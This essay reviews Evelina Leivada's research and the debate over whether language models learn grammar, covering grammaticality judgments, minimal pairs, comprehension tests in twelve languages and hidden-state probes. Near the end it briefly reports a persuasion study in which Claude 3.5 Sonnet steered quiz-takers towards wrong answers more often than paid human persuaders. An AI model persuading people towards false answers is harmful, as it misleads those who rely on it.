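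The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the stability results. Language models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw, and the researchers left the settings at their defaults. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent will answer "no" about three times in ten. The same model set to give the most likely answer would be almost perfectly stable, with no change in what it has learned about grammar. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that randomness should affect the phrasing of an answer and not its truth. That is fair to expect of a product, but the randomness still makes instability a poor guide to what the model has learned. Randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy, however. When the researchers counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7 to 85 per cent.

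### The critics' minimal pairs

In February 2024, five researchers circulated a critique, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024), which PNAS published that August. They objected first to the question itself, because being able to use a language is different from being able to say what is "grammatically correct" in it. Leivada had met the same problem with dialect speakers in Cyprus.

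Jennifer Hu, then at Harvard, and her colleagues instead looked at string probability, the likelihood a model assigns to a sequence of words. They put it on a scale called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal of a sentence = −log P(first word) − log P(second word given the first) − …

Lower surprisal means that the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. They then built minimal pairs, each made of two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical, could be paired with "Gary perhaps still drives to work". The model passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability.

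Both GPT-3 models passed all or nearly all the pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding. People had done badly on centre embedding too, with 47.1 per cent correct in the 2023 data, so the trophy sentence is a poor example of a human strength. Across the pairs, the less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

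Hu and colleagues also questioned which answers should count as right. The 2023 study treated "themselves" for one person as an error, but one group of participants accepted every such sentence, probably because singular "themselves" is part of their English. About 43 per cent accepted adverb orders like "still perhaps". Dentella and colleagues had allowed for some variation between speakers but attributed human errors mostly to factors like fatigue and distraction, whereas Hu and colleagues saw much more variation.

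They could have added adjective order. The 2023 study counts adjective order violations as ungrammatical, although Leivada and Westergaard had concluded from their Greek experiment that the order is only a preference. English speakers may be stricter, but Leivada's earlier result is a reason to doubt that these violations are ungrammatical.

Finally, Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction that people had received, to answer C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the human participants.

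The critics confirmed that the GPT-3 models were bad at this task, however the question was asked. But they weakened the finding of a bias, because it mostly vanished with a small change of instructions. Such a bias is little evidence of how a model represents grammar.

### Different standards for people and machines?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in PNAS the same day (*Reply to Hu et al*, 2024), objecting that the critics had changed the test. Participants had judged one sentence at a time, while the models now only had to assign a higher probability to one sentence than to its partner. More than half of the sentences were also new. The three researchers argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cut-off in Hu's data classified only 60 per cent of sentences correctly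 for text-davinci-002 and 58 per cent for text-davinci-003, close to the accuracy in the original study.

This shows that you can't determine whether a sentence is grammatical from its probability alone, but not that the models lack grammatical knowledge, because other things also affect surprisal. "Dogs barks" is ungrammatical but short and made of common words. "The ornithologist's provisional report on lapwings disappointed the committee" is grammatical, but it probably has a much higher surprisal because it is longer and contains rarer words. Minimal pairs are useful because they keep length and word frequency roughly constant.

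Leivada, Dentella and Günther answered this defence in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, a longer article published in *Biolinguistics* in April 2024, before the two PNAS letters. They argued that people need no comparison sentence, so if models do, the two already differ. They also tried average surprisal per word, which corrects for length, and it worked slightly worse. They then repeated the analysis on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of sentences, and the best cut-offs were right 55 to 61 per cent of the time.

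But the difference they describe is between a probability and a judgment, and nobody can measure the probabilities in a person's head. They made that point themselves when they objected to Hu's comparison of human judgments with model probabilities. It is a good objection to the word "human-like", but it counts equally against using a probability cut-off to show that models fall short of people.

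Leivada and colleagues also objected to how Hu and colleagues had scored the answers. One model had responded to the C-or-N question with "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which was counted as a correct C. No one would accept such an answer from a human participant. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as wrong, people again did better than both GPT-3 models. But the correction did not bring down the newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they conceded "indeed do better".

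They suggested, without direct evidence, that the newer models might have been trained on the test sentences, which were online and under discussion on social media. The dataset's deposit is dated 23 October 2023, about four months before the critique, so there was little time for it to enter a model's training data. Their stronger argument was that scoring higher than people is not the same as behaving like them. Where many native speakers reject the official label, as with "themselves", a perfect score matches the researchers' judgments more closely than the speakers'.

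### How narrow was the claim?

The *Biolinguistics* article names three caveats. The "problem of double standards" covers the comparisons just described. The "human-like paradox" is calling a model human-like without suitable human data. "Unlicensed generalizations" are inferences from one task to a general ability. A model may give the right answers without working as a person does.

Leivada and colleagues said that the same caution applied to failures. Hu had summarised their 2023 paper on social media as arguing that large language models are not good at language. They said this misrepresented them, because they had claimed only that the tested models could not find the boundaries of grammar as well as people in one judgment task.

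In the 2023 paper, Dentella and colleagues limited their conclusions to the tested models "at their current stage of development", but they were less careful about what the task revealed. They wrote that the models could answer the questions but had not learned the grammatical rules involved or what the words mean. This claim about the models' knowledge is much broader than saying they performed poorly on a judgment task. The minimal pairs are evidence against the part about grammar, since a model that had learned none of the relevant rules would be unlikely to prefer the grammatical sentence so consistently.

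*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), a survey by a philosopher at Macquarie University, also provides independent evidence on that point. It describes a growing number of studies suggesting that language models can learn hierarchical syntax, some of them from amounts of text closer to what a child hears. The 2023 data support the narrower claim that three models from the winter of 2022–23 were much worse than people at rejecting ungrammatical sentences when asked about them directly.

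## What has her group found since, and how well does it hold up?

Leivada has had her own team since 2024. Spain's State Research Agency gave her 336,380 euros for TURING ("The Language Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Applications"), which ran from April 2024 to June 2026. According to the Centre de Lingüística Teòrica's *TURING* page, the project aimed to test AI applications in different languages, on everything from word endings to conversational meaning. The page lists four postdoctoral researchers, and Marcus and Murphy as board members. The project belongs to the centre, which Leivada has directed since December 2025.

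A second grant, 198,750 euros from Spanish and German funders, pays for MESSI, which she and Günther are running from 2025 to 2028. It returns to her question of whether the distance between a bilingual's languages matters. Existing measures of distance compare vocabulary or grammar, and she and Günther want one that compares meanings. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Measuring Semantic Similarity in Bilinguals and Language Models*, they hope to use language models to measure this distance, but first they have to check the models' figures against those of people who speak eight different languages.

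### Was Franck read to?

The 2023 experiment tested whether models could judge if sentences were grammatical. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), Dentella, Günther, Murphy, Marcus and Leivada tested whether models understood what sentences meant. They wrote 40 very short texts in common words, each followed by a yes-or-no question. In one, Franck reads to himself, while John reads to himself, Anthony and Franck, and the question is whether Franck was read to. Reaching the correct answer, yes, requires keeping track of who did what to whom, but no knowledge of the world.

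Seven models and 400 people answered the questions several times each, both freely and in one word. People were right 89 per cent of the time and ChatGPT-4 83 per cent. None of the other models reached 70 per cent.

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. Two of the four researchers, Hu and Mahowald, had also written the 2024 critique in PNAS. When the team stopped people from rereading the text, human accuracy fell to 73 per cent, below GPT-4's 81. OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, got everything right.

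Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) replied in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that a ban on rereading may give the models an unfair advantage, because human memory is limited in ways that theirs is not. The objection is reasonable, since people can normally look back at a written text, but it doesn't affect the result for o1, which beat people whether or not they could reread. OpenAI had released a first version of o1 two months before the *Scientific Reports* paper came out, so the paper's conclusion about "current" models was already out of date for English.

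Her group had seen a similar improvement on grammar. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024; published in *PLoS ONE* in 2025) tested larger models on four of the phenomena from the 2023 study. ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than people overall, at 80 per cent to their 76, but still less accurate on the ungrammatical sentences. Her group thought it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone would close that gap. The comparison reveals little about the effect of size, because the three models also differed in their training and OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4.

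### The same questions in twelve languages

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) extended the 40-question test to eleven more languages. Native-speaker linguists adapted the texts. Forty native speakers of each of the twelve languages took the test, 480 people in all, and GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took it 40 times per language. Every question appeared three times, with an instruction to answer in one word.

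The table gives estimated accuracy in half of the languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People did significantly better in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian.

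Moskvina and colleagues report each gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. In Catalan, that is 94/6 = 15.7 for people and 92/8 = 11.5 for GPT-4o. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.36, where 1 would mean no difference. In Japanese the ratio is 28.4 (or 34 if calculated from the rounded percentages in the table). That doesn't mean people were 28 times as accurate, because odds climb steeply as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Odds ratios can therefore make a gap look larger than it is, although the Japanese gap is still large, at 98 against 59 per cent.

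Surprisingly, none of the three models did best in English, which ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Moskvina and colleagues call this a "Romance puzzle" and suggest that tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces before processing it, may suit Spanish and Italian better. They also report that models did better in languages close to Spanish, and that the number of speakers mattered more for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

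I would trust the accuracies much more than the explanations, which rest on only twelve languages. The analysis treats thousands of answers per language as if each were independent evidence about the effect of script or number of speakers, which makes the results look far more certain than they are. The researchers also chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that models did best in it, so some of the advantage of being close to Spanish was expected. Japanese doesn't fit the suggestion that low scores reflect a lack of data, since it has over 120 million speakers, far more than Catalan or Italian.

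In 2023, Dentella and colleagues found the models less stable than people. In later tests, Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. Only GPT-4o still tended to be less consistent.

A smaller study examined word endings using a wug test, which the psychologist Jean Berko devised for children in 1958. You hear that a creature is called a "wug" and have to say what two of them are called. Since the word is invented, nobody can have memorised the plural. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models inflected them about as accurately as people did, and did better in the two languages with more speakers than in the two with fewer, regardless of how complicated the grammar was.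 Four languages are very few for separating the effect of speaker numbers from that of grammar, and in the comprehension test GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan, which has fewer speakers, than in English. Still, the models clearly succeeded at a task that requires applying a pattern to new words.

### A "stubbornly resilient wall"

The group's harshest verdict came from testing a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave the model 26 prompts, three times each, on its "high" reasoning setting. They concluded that deep learning had hit a "stubbornly resilient wall" in building the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and that more computing power would not readily overcome it.

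Some of the failures look real. When asked for an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote a surreal but grammatical one. In a series of six requests for grammatical violations, its first three answers failed, and it produced ungrammatical sentences only after the researchers corrected it.

People share some of the model's other failures. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", and Greek monolinguals in Leivada's 2021 experiment rejected only 39 per cent of such sentences. It also failed to detect the missing verb in a centre-embedded sentence, a type on which people scored 47 per cent in the 2023 data. The described method includes no human comparison group, so it is unclear how people would have done on the same prompts.

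The scoring is also open to dispute. When Murphy and colleagues asked for a sentence that breaks a rule, the model offered "Who did who see?", and they marked this wrong because they consider it a normal question. Yet generative textbooks treat moving an object past a subject question word as a violation, with "What did who buy?" as a stock example. In a set of 16 sentences, the model rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones but also three of the five that the researchers counted as grammatical. One of these was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which the standard textbook rule for reflexives also excludes, although many speakers accept it. Another, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", works only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot.

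Even if every reported failure was real, testing one model could not show that more computing power wouldn't help. The model tested, o3-mini, was small, and OpenAI had released the full o3 three months before the paper was submitted to the journal. Murphy and colleagues call the report preliminary and note that the samples are small, which makes the talk of a wall even harder to justify.

The paper appeared in *Biolinguistics*, where Leivada is an associate editor, and Grohmann, her co-author since her years in Cyprus, was the handling editor. A claim this strong would have been more convincing after review at a journal with no ties to its authors, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

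### Cold water, water cold and cold laptops

The 2025 preprint replying to Goldberg was mainly about string probability, and continued the dispute with Hu and colleagues. Leivada and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had paired grammatical sentences only with ungrammatical ones, so any rise in surprisal was bound to look like a reaction to bad grammar. They compared inferring bad grammar from surprisal to judging whether a dish has too much salt by watching the diner's face. Disgust is a good guide if salt is the only thing that can be wrong, but the diner may be reacting to too much oregano instead.

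They therefore wrote 50 sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in four ways:

- *less frequent but normal*: "cold beer"
- *ungrammatical*: "water cold"
- *pragmatically odd*, meaning strange but possible: "cold tears"
- *semantically odd*, because nobody can drink them: "cold laptops"

In eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, all three kinds of faulty or odd ending raised surprisal well above that of the normal sentences. "Cold laptops" raised it more than the ungrammatical "water cold" in every model. "Cold tears" raised it about as much as "water cold" in seven models and more in the eighth, a version of DeepSeek-R1. If surprisal tracked grammar in particular, "water cold" should have raised it the most.

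This is good evidence that high surprisal alone doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. It is weaker evidence against Hu's minimal pairs, which never relied on that inference. In this experiment too, the models assigned higher surprisal to the ungrammatical member of a pair. Leivada and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model may assign a higher probability to "cold water" simply because "water cold" matches so little in its training data.

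The phrase "impossible language" in the title is also too strong for the sentences used. In the debate that Chomsky started, an impossible language is one with rules that no human language could have, such as putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English, but Spanish and Catalan use the same order (*agua fría*, *aigua freda*).

Leivada and colleagues only partly agree with Chomsky, though. In a 2023 newspaper article, he and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. In the preprint, Leivada and colleagues say this claim needs reconsideration because the models clearly react to patterns they have never met. They also concede Piantadosi's point that linguists often invoke impossible languages without a solid theory of what makes a grammar impossible. The preprint's title is also softer than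 an earlier version listed on Leivada's CV, which said that probabilities "cannot distinguish" possible from impossible language, without the word "reliably".

### Looking inside the models

The preprint concludes that anyone who thinks models can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical language needs a different method to show it. Two papers from 2026 provide one. When a model processes a sentence, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can test whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information by training a very simple classifier, called a probe, on them.

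In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to separate the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists had written to test grammar. The probe did better than string probability at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It did worse on pairs that differed only in plausibility, as you would hope from a grammar detector.

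The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. For one of Google's Gemma models, the English-trained probe reached 0.83 in Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability. In Russian the probe was still far from reliable, at 0.65 compared with 0.47 for probability.

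Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = mean(grammatical) − mean(ungrammatical)

This gives a direction in the space of hidden states. After centring the data, they classified a new sentence x as grammatical if θ · x was greater than zero. Their material included the sentences from Leivada's PNAS study. A direction found with one kind of error often worked for other kinds, and other properties such as plausibility did not fully explain it.

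These results partly support Leivada. Wang and colleagues, who include Roger Levy, one of her critics from 2024, cite her papers when they say that probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly overall. But the results also count against the 2023 claim that the models had not learned the grammatical rules involved, because their hidden states contain something close to a general distinction between good and bad sentences. A probe can't show that the model uses this information when it writes or answers questions. Testing that would require changing the hidden states and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

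### Birds and airplanes

Elena Callegari and Annika Simonsen of the University of Iceland object to using traditional linguistic tests to judge what language models know about language. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), Callegari and Simonsen argue that the traditional tests were built to reveal human competence, and that language models have no competence in that sense. Similarly, a test of wing-flapping would tell you little about an airplane, which doesn't fly the way a bird does. The two researchers accept tests of how well a model performs, as long as nobody draws conclusions about its competence from them.

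If a high score on grammaticality judgments can't show that a model has human-like competence, a low score is equally poor evidence that the model lacks it. This doesn't affect Leivada's comprehension studies much, since a wrong answer about who deceived whom is a failure of performance whatever caused it. It is a bigger problem for the o3 paper, because its title is about what ChatGPT represents rather than how well it performs.

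Her group had already given a partial defence in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, where Dentella and colleagues wrote that anyone who wants to treat language models as theories of human language has to show that the models can tell which sentences the language allows. On that view, the tests are a fair way to examine a claim made by others. This is a good answer to Piantadosi, but it doesn't support broader statements about what AI can or can't understand.

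### Her public claims about AI

Leivada has argued publicly that making AI useful and safe requires knowing its shortcomings. The multilingual results give a practical example, since each of those three models was much less reliable at reading comprehension for a Greek or Japanese speaker than for a Spanish speaker.

Language models can also pose a risk by being persuasive, whether or not they understand language as people do. Leivada is one of about 40 authors of *Large Language Models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, a 2025 preprint led by Philipp Schoenegger. In the experiment, people took a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, including when it was arguing for the wrong answer.

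Knowing AI's shortcomings also requires testing the systems people use now, but there seem to be no published reruns of her group's tests on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is Goldberg's result for o1, which suggests that the English comprehension questions would no longer be hard. Tests in Greek and Japanese would be more informative.

Leivada has also said that reasoning cannot emerge from statistical inference, which is hard to reconcile with what language models have done in mathematics. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and both models worked within the contestants' time limit. They wrote full proofs in ordinary language, which we would call reasoning if a student had written them.

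She could reply that such models are no longer trained only to predict text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, and let it work through many intermediate steps before it responds. So the Olympiad results don't show that next-word prediction alone is enough. But reinforcement learning is statistical too, since it makes the kinds of steps that led to right answers more probable. Alternatively, she could reserve "reasoning" for a particular process inside the mind. Then no proof written by a model could count against her, but her claim would no longer imply that AI systems will fail at any particular task.
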